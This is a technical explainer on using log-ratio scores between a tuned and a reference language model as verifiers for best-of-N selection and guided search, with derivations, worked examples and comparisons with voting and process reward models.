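# Log-likelihood-ratio scores as verifiers for best-of-N selection and guided search

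## Choosing among several sampled solutions

A log-likelihood-ratio verifier scores solutions that a language model has produced. The score is the logarithm of the ratio of a solution's probabilities under two models, one of which has had extra training towards good solutions. The verifier is one of several methods that use additional computation after training, in which a model attempts the same problem many times and some procedure then picks the attempt to return.

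Repeated attempts differ because language models generate text partly by chance. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) based on the text so far, the software draws one token from that distribution, and the process repeats until the solution ends. The model that samples the solutions is called the generator, and each solution is called a candidate. Sampling candidates takes computing time but requires no labels.

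### Coverage

The basic measure of a generator is pass@1, the probability that one sample is correct, averaged over the problems of a benchmark. With N samples per problem one can also measure coverage, or pass@N: the share of problems for which at least one of the N samples is correct. If each sample solves a given problem with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one succeeds is

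$$1-(1-p)^N$$

A generator that solves a problem 5% of the time has an 81% chance of producing at least one correct solution in 32 samples and a 99.4% chance in 100.

The formula holds for one problem at a time. Putting a benchmark's average success rate in place of p gives too high a figure, as Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, prove, because benchmarks mix easy and hard problems. Take one problem that the generator always solves and one that it never solves. The average is 50% and the formula predicts 75% coverage from two samples, but true coverage stays at 50% however many samples one draws. Researchers therefore estimate coverage from counts. They draw N samples per problem, count the c correct ones, and for any k up to N compute

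$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\binom{N-c}{k}\Big/\binom{N}{k}$$

averaged over problems. The fraction is the probability that k samples picked at random from the N are all wrong.

When a program can check every candidate, accuracy equals coverage, the share of problems for which at least one sample is correct. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) ran the open model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues with unit tests. It resolved 15.9% of the issues with one sample and 56% with 250. Most questions have no such tests, so selecting among the samples requires another method.

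### Selection rules and the labels they need

Majority voting returns the most frequent final answer among the samples. It needs no labels, only answers that a program can compare. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced it as self-consistency in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. They hypothesized that correct derivations tend to reach the same answer even when their steps differ, while faulty derivations tend to reach different ones. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, Google's PaLM-540B scored 56.5% when it always chose the most likely next token and 74.4% with a majority vote over 40 samples. The winning answer does not need an actual majority. *Funnel of Thoughts* (Park, Han and colleagues, 2026) notes that on its hardest problems, the winning answer often has less than half of the votes.

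Best-of-N keeps the candidate with the highest score. This rule needs no labels, but the scorer usually does. The scorer is often an outcome reward model, which is trained to score complete solutions using a label for each one, such as right or wrong. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) applied this approach to maths word problems in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, which also introduced the GSM8K dataset. They credit an earlier sample-and-rank system for collaborative storytelling, which Nichols and colleagues trained on human preferences, and concurrent work on mathematics by Shen and colleagues.

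The method Cobbe and colleagues used is still largely current. They fine-tuned a generator for only two passes over the training problems, because longer training made its samples too alike. They then drew 100 solutions per training problem, marked each one right or wrong by its final answer alone, and trained a separate verifier on those marks. At test time the verifier ranked 100 new solutions and the top one became the output. Marking by final answer takes little effort, but it also passes solutions that reach the right number through bad reasoning. With a six-billion-parameter verifier, accuracy rose up to about 400 candidates and then fell, which they attributed to the growing risk of finding a wrong solution that the verifier scores highly.

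An explicit process reward model has a separate output for scoring each step of a solution, and usually needs a label for every step. The survey *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025) distinguishes process reward models from outcome reward models by this step-level scoring. Labeling steps takes a lot of work, since a single solution may need a dozen labels.

Weighted voting adds up the scores of all samples that share a final answer and returns the answer with the largest total. It requires the same labels as the scores it uses. Majority voting, best-of-N and weighted voting can each return a different answer from the same samples. Suppose three samples give the answer 12 and score 0.2 each, two give 15 and score 0.7 and 0.6, and one gives 18 and scores 0.9. Majority voting returns 12, best-of-N returns 18, and weighted voting returns 15, because its total is 1.3, compared with 0.9 for 18 and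 0.6 for 12.

### The gap between available and selected answers

*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) defines the generation-verification gap as coverage minus the share of problems on which the selector's choice is correct. This gap can be very wide. Brown and colleagues sampled Meta's open model Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 128 competition problems from the MATH benchmark. Going from 100 to 10,000 samples raised coverage from 82.9% to 98.44%. They tested several selectors, including majority voting and reward models, and the one that improved most over the same range went from 40.50% to 41.41% of problems correct.

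The size of the gap varies across later measurements. For example, Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, applied different selectors to the same 32 samples for each of 512 GSM8K questions.

| Source | Generator and problems | N | One sample | Majority voting | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hou | OLMo-2 1B, GSM8K | 32 | 20.9% | 45.5% | 77.2% |
| Bay and Yearick | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, MATH-500 | 256 | about 27% | 45% | 88% |
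| Saad-Falcon and colleagues | Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, mean of four benchmarks | 100 | 68.4% | 72.2% | 91.9% |
| Park and colleagues | Six open reasoning models, AIME 2024 and 2025 | 32 | 60.7% | 75.0% | 83.1% |

The rows differ in generator, problems and N, so they cannot be read as a trend. Even the reasoning models in the last row score eight points less than they could, on competition problems where voting already does well. Better scoring can recover part of this loss. In the experiment by Saad-Falcon and colleagues, the single reward model ranked highest on a public leaderboard reached 72.7%, barely more than voting, while a weighted combination of 33 reward models and prompted judges reached 87.7%.

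Voting stalls because its winner converges to the generator's most common answer as N grows, a result Bay and Yearick make precise. If the generator gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, additional samples make voting more likely to pick the wrong answer, even as coverage of that problem approaches 100%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that voting backfired in this way on 56.6% of problems for one family of small models and 65.7% for another.

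A scorer can exceed that limit, but it has to be very accurate. Hou took a perfect checker, which achieves 77.2% on the pool in the table, and flipped its verdicts at random. Flipping 10% of them cut accuracy to 53.1%, and flipping 30% cut it to 28.7%. Small error rates can do this much damage because wrong candidates may greatly outnumber correct ones. Suppose one of 32 candidates is correct and the selector submits a random candidate from those the checker accepts, a rule that *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) analyses. With 10% of verdicts flipped, the checker accepts about three of the 31 wrong candidates, and the selector submits the correct one only 27% of the time. Hou also tried a checker that checked only whether the answer had the required format. It scored 21.3%, about the same as taking a single sample.

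Sampling more solutions cannot make up for an inaccurate selector. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) constructs tasks in which more sampling makes a useful candidate more likely to appear, but a selector without outside information gets no better at recognising it. Reliable selection on these tasks requires an additional signal, such as test results, a proof checker or a trained reviewer. In the log-ratio method, that signal comes from the data used to tune one of the two models.

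### From token probabilities to the log-ratio score

A token probability is the number that a model assigns to a token, given the problem and all the tokens before it. The product of the token probabilities is the probability of the whole text. For a long text this product is minute, so people work with its logarithm, which turns the product into a sum:

$$\log \pi(y\mid x)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

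Here π is the model, x the problem, y the solution, y_t its t-th token, y_{<t} the tokens before y_t, and T the number of tokens. Logarithms are natural.

The scorer that takes the least compute ranks candidates by their log-probability under the generator, which any language model provides. It works badly because nearly every token lowers the sum and none can raise it, so the ranking favors short solutions. For example, 100 tokens with probability 0.9 each add up to −10.5, and 200 such tokens to −21.1, regardless of whether the mathematics is correct. Wang and colleagues tried weighting votes by probability for PaLM-540B on GSM8K. Raw probabilities gave 59.9% accuracy, compared with 74.4% for an unweighted vote. Averaging the log-probability over the number of tokens raised accuracy to 74.1%, but this was still no better than the unweighted vote, because the averages were nearly equal for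 right and wrong solutions.

The summed log-probability of a solution depends not only on its length and how well it solves the problem, but also on how ordinary its wording is. A stock phrase such as "let us go through this step by step" is easy to predict after almost any problem, so it lowers the sum only slightly, while an apt but unusual substitution lowers it a lot. Averaging per token does not separate ordinary wording from a good solution. Log-probability also has not done well in recent tests of selection. *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) lists log-probability ranking among the methods that failed to close the gap consistently, and *When Self-Consistency Backfires* reports that the log-probability margin of the answer token also failed as a signal.

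The log-ratio score brings in a second model to remove the ordinary part. The tuned model is the one with the extra training. The reference model is usually its starting checkpoint, that is, the saved state of the same model before that training. The score of a solution is

$$s(x,y)=\beta\,\log\frac{\pi_{\text{tuned}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}=\beta\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\frac{\pi_{\text{tuned}}(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})}$$

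where β is a positive constant that sets the scale. Changing β stretches or shrinks all scores alike and leaves the order of the candidates as it was. Neither model has to be the generator: both simply read a finished text and return token probabilities for it.

Suppose a solution has reached "7 × 6" and continues with three tokens: an equals sign, "42" and a full stop. The probabilities below are invented.

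| Token | Tuned model | Reference model | Ratio | Log of ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| = | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.000 |
| 42 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 3.0 | 1.099 |
| . | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | −0.223 |

The tuned model assigns the three tokens a joint probability of 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.216, and the reference model assigns them 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.09. The ratio is 2.4, and its logarithm is 0.875, which equals the sum of the last column. Multiplying by β = 0.1 gives a log-ratio score of about 0.088.

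The equals sign contributes nothing to the score because both models assign it the same probability. Stock phrases, common notation and even long stretches of routine algebra should also have similar probabilities under both models and cancel in the division, leaving the tokens on which the extra training changed the model's predictions. How far those changes track correctness depends on the training data. In the example, the tuned model assigns the full stop a lower probability, perhaps because its training solutions continued at such places, and this lowers the score for a reason unrelated to arithmetic. Small differences like this accumulate over a long text, so the division doesn't entirely remove the effect of length.

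Because the score is a sum over tokens, one can also compute it for part of a solution. The prefix score is the log-ratio score summed from the start of a solution up to a given point. In the example, counting from the equals sign, it is 0.110 after "42". The step score is the sum over the tokens of a single reasoning step. Being able to compute these partial sums does not by itself show that they indicate the quality of an unfinished solution.

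### Searching with a score

Reranking waits until all candidates are complete. A search uses scores earlier, to decide which unfinished solutions deserve more computation.

Beam search keeps a fixed number of partial solutions, say four. The generator proposes several next steps for each, the scorer rates all the extended versions, and the search keeps the four best for the next round and permanently discards the rest. The search ends when the remaining solutions are complete.

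Tree search stores partial solutions as nodes in a tree, so it can return to an earlier node when later steps turn out badly. It repeatedly picks a node to extend, typically favoring those with high scores and those it has rarely visited. It then adds one or more next steps there and updates the records of the nodes above with the new scores. This takes more bookkeeping than beam search and usually more model calls.

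Both depend on scoring partial solutions, and a scorer that ranks complete solutions well may be of little use for that.

The first step is to obtain the two models by tuning on labelled solutions, preference pairs or demonstrations (worked solutions by an expert or a stronger model, without matching incorrect ones). Both models then assign probabilities to the tokens of each candidate, and these probabilities give a score for reranking finished solutions or guiding a search. The last step is to compare this method with majority voting and an explicit process reward model on problems with known answers, using the same candidates for all three.

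## What the ratio of two models' probabilities measures

A prefix score helps a search only if it carries information about how the unfinished solution may end. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024) proved in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* that the prefix score exactly equals an unusual kind of average of the final scores the solution would receive if the reference model wrote the rest. The proof takes a few lines of algebra and assumes nothing about how the two models were trained. Because the identity holds for every pair of models, it cannot show that a particular pair gives high scores to good mathematics.

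### The derivation

Let $y_{\le t}$ be the first t tokens of a solution and z a completion, meaning all the tokens from there to the end. Both models read the same problem x, which the formulas leave out for brevity. In this notation the prefix score is

$$s(y_{\le t})=\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\text{tuned}}(y_{\le t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\le t})}$$

and the finished solution has the score $s(y_{\le t},z)$. Now suppose the reference model writes the completion. Dividing the final score by β and raising e to that power undoes the logarithm and leaves the plain ratio:

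$$e^{s(y_{\le t},z)/\beta}=\frac{\pi_{\text{tuned}}(y_{\le t},z)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\le t},z)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{tuned}}(y_{\le t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\le t})}\cdot\frac{\pi_{\text{tuned}}(z\mid y_{\le t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z\mid y_{\le t})}$$

The second equality holds because a language model's probability for a text is its probability for the beginning times its probability for the rest given that beginning. To take the expectation, weight each completion by the reference model's probability of writing it:

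$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid y_{\le t})}\left[e^{s(y_{\le t},z)/\beta}\right]=\frac{\pi_{\text{tuned}}(y_{\le t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\le t})}\sum_z \pi_{\text{ref}}(z\mid y_{\le t})\,\frac{\pi_{\text{tuned}}(z\mid y_{\le t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z\mid y_{\le t})}$$

The factor for the prefix is the same for every completion, so it stands outside the sum. Inside the sum the reference probabilities cancel, which leaves the tuned model's probabilities for all possible completions, and these add up to 1. Taking the logarithm and multiplying by β gives the result:

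$$s(y_{\le t})=\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid y_{\le t})}\left[e^{s(y_{\le t},z)/\beta}\right]$$

The right-hand side is an exponential average. It gives high final scores more weight than an ordinary average does.

The cancellation requires the reference model to give positive probability to every completion that the tuned model could write. Otherwise the sum leaves out some completions and falls short of 1. Standard language models give every token a positive probability, so the condition normally holds unless software sets the probabilities of unlikely tokens to zero. The tuned model's completions must also end, either on their own or at a length limit.

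Yuan and colleagues prove the same statement by induction, working backward from the last token. Neither proof depends on generating text from left to right. *RFG* (2025) extends the identity to diffusion language models, which fill in masked text over several rounds. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) uses a closely related identity, in which the ideal weight for a partial text reflects the expected value of its completions under a base model.

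*From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) gave an earlier version of this result for direct preference optimization (DPO), which tunes a model on pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer. The paper treats each token as an action and shows that, for the optimal tuned model, a token's log-ratio score is its immediate reward plus the change in value from before the token to after it. The value of a prefix is the exponential average of future reward over the reference model's completions. If reward arrives only at the end of a solution, these changes sum to the prefix score, which is the value of the prefix minus the value of the problem alone. Yuan and colleagues extended this to other ways of training the two models, since the algebra doesn't depend on the training objective. They define a step's reward as the prefix score after the step minus the prefix score before it, which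 is the step score.

### A two-step example

Suppose β = 1 and a problem's solutions have two steps. The reference model writes A as the first step with probability 0.5, and after A it writes a right or a wrong ending with probability 0.5 each. The tuned model writes A with probability 0.8, and after A it writes the right ending with probability 0.9 and the wrong one with probability 0.1. Otherwise, both models write a different first step, B.

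| Text so far | Reference model | Tuned model | Ratio | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.80 | 1.60 | 0.47 |
| A, right ending | 0.25 | 0.72 | 2.88 | 1.06 |
| A, wrong ending | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.32 | −1.14 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.40 | −0.92 |

The prefix score of A is log 1.6 = 0.47, which can be computed before either ending is generated. Averaging the two ratios over the reference model's endings gives 0.5 × 2.88 + 0.5 × 0.32 = 1.6, as the identity requires. The step score is log 1.8 = 0.59 for the right ending and log 0.2 = −1.61 for the wrong one. Adding 0.47 to each step score gives that ending's final score in the table.

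The ordinary average of the two final scores is −0.04, well below 0.47, and the maximum is 1.06. Yuan and colleagues prove that the prefix score always lies between these two:

$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[s(y_{\le t},z)\right]\;\le\; s(y_{\le t})\;\le\;\max_z\, s(y_{\le t},z)$$

The lower bound holds because the logarithm of an average is never below the average of the logarithms. The upper bound holds because an average of the exponentials never exceeds the largest of them. The gap to the lower bound equals β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the reference model's completions from the tuned model's. KL divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are. The gap is zero if the two models would complete the prefix with the same probabilities, and it is 0.51 after A.

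One can also average over the tuned model's completions. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Entropy-Regularized Process Reward Model*, derive this second form for an optimally tuned model, and the algebra above gives it for any pair in which each model can write whatever the other can:

$$s(y_{\le t})=-\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\pi_{\text{tuned}}(\cdot\mid y_{\le t})}\left[e^{-s(y_{\le t},z)/\beta}\right]$$

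In the example this is −log(0.9/2.88 + 0.1/0.32) = −log 0.625, which is again 0.47. The minus signs give low final scores extra weight, so the same number is an optimistic average over the reference model's endings and a pessimistic one over the tuned model's, whose ordinary average after A is 0.84. A prefix score therefore always falls between the mean final score under the reference model and the mean under the tuned model.

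Yuan and colleagues add that the prefix score approaches the mean of the final scores as β grows without limit and their maximum as β shrinks to zero, which is correct if the final scores stay fixed. With endings held at 1.06 and −1.14, the exponential average is 0.02 for β = 10 and 0.99 for β = 0.1. But when the two models are fixed, the final scores scale with β. At β = 0.1 the endings score 0.106 and −0.114 and the prefix scores 0.047, which is the same relative position between mean and maximum as at β = 1. Changing β for an existing pair therefore doesn't move the prefix score relatively closer to the mean or the maximum. During training, β affects which tuned model is produced.

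### Whose score, and whose completions

In the example, the tuned model puts most of its probability on the right ending. If bad training had instead given the right ending 0.1 and the wrong one 0.9, the right ending would score −1.14 and the wrong one 1.06. The prefix score of A would still be 0.47, and the reference model's average ratio after A would still be 1.6. The identity would therefore still hold exactly, even though the pair would rank the wrong ending above the right one. It would also hold if the tuned model had random weights, or if the two models were identical, in which case every score and both sides of the equation would be zero.

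Rafailov and colleagues similarly observe that any language model is optimal for some reward, and add that the training data determine how close the learned quantity comes to the true one. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) proves a version of this for the log-ratio itself, showing that a tuned model is the best solution to the optimisation problem that its own log-ratio score defines. The prefix score therefore predicts the score that the same two models will assign later. Only data can show whether this later score tracks correctness.

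This weakens one of the arguments in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*. The usual automatic way to label a reasoning step is to have a model complete the solution several times from that step and check the final answers. The mean label is the share of completions that are correct, and the hard label is 1 if at least one is correct and 0 otherwise. Yuan and colleagues argue that mean labels are too low on difficult problems, where a model rarely reaches a correct answer, and that hard labels are too high. They suggest that the prefix score could avoid both errors because it lies between a mean and a maximum. But their proof uses the mean and maximum of the pair's own final score, while the labels record checked answers, so it doesn't show that the prefix score lies between the mean label and the hard label.

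A stronger case for the method starts from an ideal tuned model. Let r be a reward that comes from outside the pair, say 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one, and let training maximise the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) gives the known solution of this problem,

$$\pi_{\text{tuned}}(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},\qquad\text{so that}\qquad s(y)=r(y)-\beta\log Z$$

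where Z is the number, different for each problem, that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Putting this score into the identity gives

$$s(y_{\le t})=\beta\log\left(1+p\,(e^{1/\beta}-1)\right)-\beta\log Z$$

where p is the share of the reference model's completions of this prefix that are correct. The expression rises with p. A perfectly trained pair would therefore rank the unfinished solutions of one problem by how often the reference model would go on to solve it from there, without sampling a single completion. Real training may fall well short of this, and Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, object that whole-solution labels constrain only the total score and leave its division among the steps largely undetermined.

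Even with an ideal pair of models, the ratio scores a prefix by averaging over the reference model's completions. In a search, the generator finishes the solution, and it may be a different model. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) states that when a search commits to one prefix and returns one completion of it, the best possible prefix score is the expected result under the model that will write the rest. Gao and colleagues likewise note that a prefix's chance of success can differ between models.

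The tree shows the size of the discrepancy. After A, a generator that finds the right ending 90% of the time has an average ratio of 0.9 × 2.88 + 0.1 × 0.32 = 2.62, whose logarithm is 0.96. A generator that finds it 10% of the time has an average ratio of 0.58, whose logarithm is −0.55. The prefix score is 0.47 for both. The error does harm when it differs between prefixes. For example, a strong generator might reliably handle a trigonometric substitution where the reference model usually fails, and the score would then steer the search away from a route that works. This source of error disappears if the generator and the reference are the same model, sampled without changes to its probabilities.

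### Why scores from different problems are not comparable

The identity also applies before the first token, where the prefix is empty and its score is zero. It then reads

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)}\left[e^{s(x,y)/\beta}\right]=1$$

for every problem x. *Direct Preference Optimization* derives the same condition from the requirement that the tuned model's probabilities add up to 1. In the tree, the two first steps give 0.5 × 1.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 1.

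Tuning can only move probability from one solution to another, so if some solutions to a problem score above zero, others must score below it. High scores must be rare among the reference model's samples, because the share that scores c or more is at most $e^{-c/\beta}$. With β = 0.05, the value that Yuan and colleagues use in most of their experiments, at most 13.5% of those samples can score 0.1 or more. The average score of the reference model's samples is never positive, because it equals −β times the KL divergence of the reference model from the tuned one, as Rafailov and colleagues derive for a single token. A negative score is therefore not evidence by itself that a solution is wrong.

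Because of the budget, the score also cannot be read as a probability of correctness. On a problem that the reference model solves 95% of the time, its correct solutions can have an average ratio of at most 1/0.95 = 1.05, so their average score is at most 0.051β, or 0.0026 with β = 0.05. Yuan and colleagues use the logistic function, which maps any score to a number between 0 and 1, in one of their training methods. It maps 0.0026 to 0.501. Read as probabilities, the scores of these correct solutions therefore cannot be high on average, even if the pair ranks all of them above the wrong ones.

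This issue remains even with perfect training. With β = 1, the ideal tuned model from above gives a correct solution to an easy problem (p = 0.95 at the start) a score of 0.03 and a wrong one −0.97. On a hard problem (p = 0.05), a correct solution scores 0.92 and a wrong one −0.08. A cutoff of 0.5 would reject every correct solution to the easy problem. A cutoff of zero would work here, but the margin is small because the wrong solution to the hard problem scores only 0.11 below the correct solution to the easy one.

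The score omits the term β log Z, which is the same for all solutions to one problem but differs between problems. Adding it back would put scores for different problems on the common scale of r, but computing Z requires summing over every possible solution. Training on pairs does not supply the term either. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) points out that it cancels in any loss that compares two answers to the same problem, so such a loss does not encourage a good estimate of it.

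*Reward Auditor* (2025) notes that one can ignore a constant that depends only on the prompt when comparing responses to the same prompt. Best-of-N makes only such comparisons, so the constant doesn't affect its choice. It can change the result of weighted voting, which adds up the scores of samples that share an answer and so counts the constant more often for answers that appear in more samples. For example, three samples that share an answer and score −0.2 each have a total of −0.6 and lose to a single sample at −0.5. Adding 1 to all four scores makes the totals 2.4 and 0.5, so the shared answer wins, although the ranking of the individual samples hasn't changed.

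### An explicit model trained on the same average

Zhang and colleagues put checked answers inside the exponential average in place of the pair's own score. They train an explicit process reward model on labels that they compute by sampling. Their label for a step is

$$\frac{1}{\eta}\log\left(\frac{1}{16}\sum_{j=1}^{16}e^{\eta r_j}\right)$$

where $r_j$ is 1 if the j-th of 16 completions from that step reaches the correct final answer and 0 if it does not, and η plays the role of 1/β. This is the quantity that the ideal tuned model would encode, apart from the constant β log Z.

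Step labels take a lot of compute to produce. The team sampled 15 solutions for each training problem from GSM8K and MATH, then generated 16 completions from every step of each solution. They did this once with Mistral-MetaMath-7B, a Mistral model fine-tuned on mathematics, and once with DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct. Each run produced about 260,000 solutions and 1.5 million labelled steps, which required about 24 million completions. A log-ratio pair needs only a label for each whole solution, so it requires none of these completions.

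With outcomes of 0 and 1, the label depends only on how many of the 16 completions are correct.

| Correct completions out of 16 | Mean label | Exponential, η = 2 | Exponential, η = 10 | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.72 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.86 | 1 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.93 | 1 |
| 16 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on each kind of label, using η = 2 for the Mistral data and η = 10 for the DeepSeek data. They scored each solution by its lowest-scoring step and chose the best of up to 64. The table gives accuracy in percent at N = 64. The generator in the first four rows also produced the training labels, while the last two rows use a stronger model.

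| Generator and problems | Without selection | Exponential labels | Mean labels | Hard labels | Outcome reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-MetaMath-7B, GSM8K | 78.1 | 89.5 | 88.9 | 89.1 | 88.1 |
| Mistral-MetaMath-7B, MATH-500 | 29.4 | 41.3 | 39.7 | 40.1 | 39.3 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct, GSM8K | 82.0 | 90.0 | 89.6 | 89.3 | 89.5 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct, MATH-500 | 42.8 | 53.5 | 50.9 | 53.1 | 51.5 |
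| DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL, MATH-500 | 51.0 | 57.0 | 55.4 | 55.6 | 53.4 |
| OpenMath2-Llama3.1-8B, MATH-500 | 66.2 | 70.4 | 68.3 | 68.8 | – |

Exponential labels score highest in every row, beating mean labels by 0.4 to 2.6 points and hard labels by 0.4 to 1.6. Where Zhang and colleagues report standard deviations over five repetitions, these range from 0.2 to 0.8 points, so the smaller leads could be due to chance. The order sometimes changes with fewer candidates. With eight candidate GSM8K solutions from Mistral-MetaMath-7B, hard labels reached 87.0% and exponential labels 86.7%. On MATH-500 with DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct, exponential labels lead hard labels by only 0.4 points at N = 64, which is unsurprising because at η = 10 a single correct completion already earns a label of 0.72.

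Exponential labels rank steps in the same order as mean labels, since both rise with the number of correct completions. Scoring each solution by its lowest-scoring step preserves that order, so two models that had learned their labels perfectly would always pick the same solution. The measured gain over mean labels must therefore come from imperfect learning, probably because different spacing between the labels changes which mistakes the training penalises most. The gain is not evidence that an exponential average measures a step's quality more accurately.

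The effect of η supports the same conclusion. Zhang and colleagues varied it from 0.1 to 20, training on each dataset separately. On GSM8K, accuracy at N = 64 was 86.1% for η = 0.1, peaked at 88.8% for η = 15 and fell to 87.2% for η = 20. Accuracy on MATH varied unevenly, from 41.0% at η = 1 to 37.4% at 5 and 40.2% at 15. These differences are larger than the lead over either baseline on the same problems, and no single value was best for both datasets. Yuan and colleagues cite this work as empirical support for the exponential average. It does show that such labels can train a useful scorer, but the labels came from checked answers at every step, and a tuned model and its reference are never given those answers.

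## Training the two models from outcome labels or preference pairs

The identity between prefix scores and final scores holds for any two models, but a pair is useful as a verifier only if its final scores separate right solutions from wrong ones. Yuan and colleagues train such a pair, a tuned model and a reference model, using only one label per solution. They call the pair an implicit process reward model, and its log-ratio gives a score for every step.

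### The procedure

A language model samples several solutions to each problem in a set with known answers, and a program marks each solution right or wrong by its final answer. The reference model and the tuned model start as copies of one checkpoint. The reference model stays fixed, while training changes the tuned model so that right solutions get higher log-ratio scores than wrong ones. Before the first update, the two models assign identical probabilities, so every solution scores zero.

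Yuan and colleagues took about 33,000 maths problems from UltraInteract, a collection of reasoning problems, and sampled eight solutions to each with Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. This gave them about 264,000 labelled solutions. They started training from the same model and chose β = 0.05 by experiment.

### Cross-entropy and DPO

A training loss is a number that falls as the scores agree better with the labels. The cross-entropy loss treats each solution separately. With l = 1 for a right solution and l = 0 for a wrong one, it is

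$$L_{\text{CE}}=-\Big[\,l\,\log\sigma\big(s(x,y)\big)+(1-l)\,\log\Big(1-\sigma\big(s(x,y)\big)\Big)\Big]$$

where s is the log-ratio score and σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^{−z}). The loss falls when a right solution's score rises and when a wrong solution's score drops.

DPO compares a right solution y⁺ with a wrong solution y⁻ to the same problem:

$$L_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(s(x,y^{+})-s(x,y^{-})\big)$$

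The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the two scores. Suppose the right solution scores 0.4 and the wrong one −0.6. The DPO loss is 0.31, and the cross-entropy loss is 0.51 for the right solution and 0.44 for the wrong one. If both scores rise by 1, the DPO loss stays at 0.31, but the cross-entropy loss falls to 0.22 for the right solution and rises to 0.91 for the wrong one, because the wrong solution now has a positive score.

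In both formulas, a smaller β requires the tuned model to move further from the reference model for the same reduction in loss. A score of 2.2, at which σ is 0.9, requires a log-ratio of 22 when β is 0.1 and 44 when β is 0.05. Over a solution of 400 tokens, a log-ratio of 44 averages 0.11 per token, which means the tuned model's probability for each token is on average about 12% higher than the reference model's.

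Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* that the cross-entropy loss can never reach zero, because a language model's probabilities must add up to 1. The minimum loss is high on easy problems, where correct solutions can score only slightly above zero on average. If the reference model solves a problem 95% of the time and β = 0.05, the average loss over its samples cannot fall below 0.66, compared with 0.69 before training. The loss on the eight training samples can fall further, since the tuned model can make those samples much more probable by making other correct solutions less probable, but this memorisation does not help score new candidates.

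DPO has no such floor, because the gap can keep growing as the wrong solution becomes less probable. Cui and colleagues compared the two losses in a short reinforcement-learning run that used the scores to train a generator. The generator's average accuracy on five maths benchmarks was 32.4% with DPO and 32.3% with cross-entropy. They kept cross-entropy because it uses less memory.

### KTO and NCA

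KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimisation) also takes solutions one at a time, each labelled good or bad. It compares each solution's score with a moving baseline, which estimates how far the tuned model as a whole has drifted from the reference model. Training pushes the scores of good solutions above the baseline and those of bad solutions below it. A solution has little effect on training once its score is far from the baseline, whether on the correct side or the wrong one. Separate weights for the two classes can compensate for an excess of good or bad solutions.

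NCA (noise contrastive alignment) trains on pairs, but its loss has separate terms for the two solutions' scores instead of a single term for the gap between them. One term raises the right solution's score, and two weaker terms lower both scores. The right solution's score therefore has a finite target above zero, while the wrong solution's score is pushed down without limit. This is meant to keep the right solution from becoming less probable during training, which DPO allows as long as the wrong solution's probability falls faster.

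DPO and NCA both need a right and a wrong solution to the same problem. KTO and cross-entropy accept unpaired solutions in any proportion, including a single solution per problem. The difference matters most for small samples. If a model solves a problem with probability p, then n samples include at least one right and one wrong solution with probability

$$1-p^n-(1-p)^n$$

A problem yields a preference pair only if its samples include both a correct and an incorrect solution. If each sample is independently correct with probability p, the chance of this is at most 50% with two samples. For p = 0.9, it is 18% with two samples and 57% with eight, so a paired dataset leaves out many of the easiest and hardest problems.

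Cross-entropy can use all the labelled solutions, but it still benefits from a balance of right and wrong ones. Yuan and colleagues discarded solutions until each problem had equal numbers of both, which raised average best-of-N accuracy from 48.4% to 49.0%. Balancing only the totals across the dataset lowered it to 47.8%. These differences are small, and neither gives much reason to discard labelled solutions when they are scarce.

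### Development cost compared with step labels

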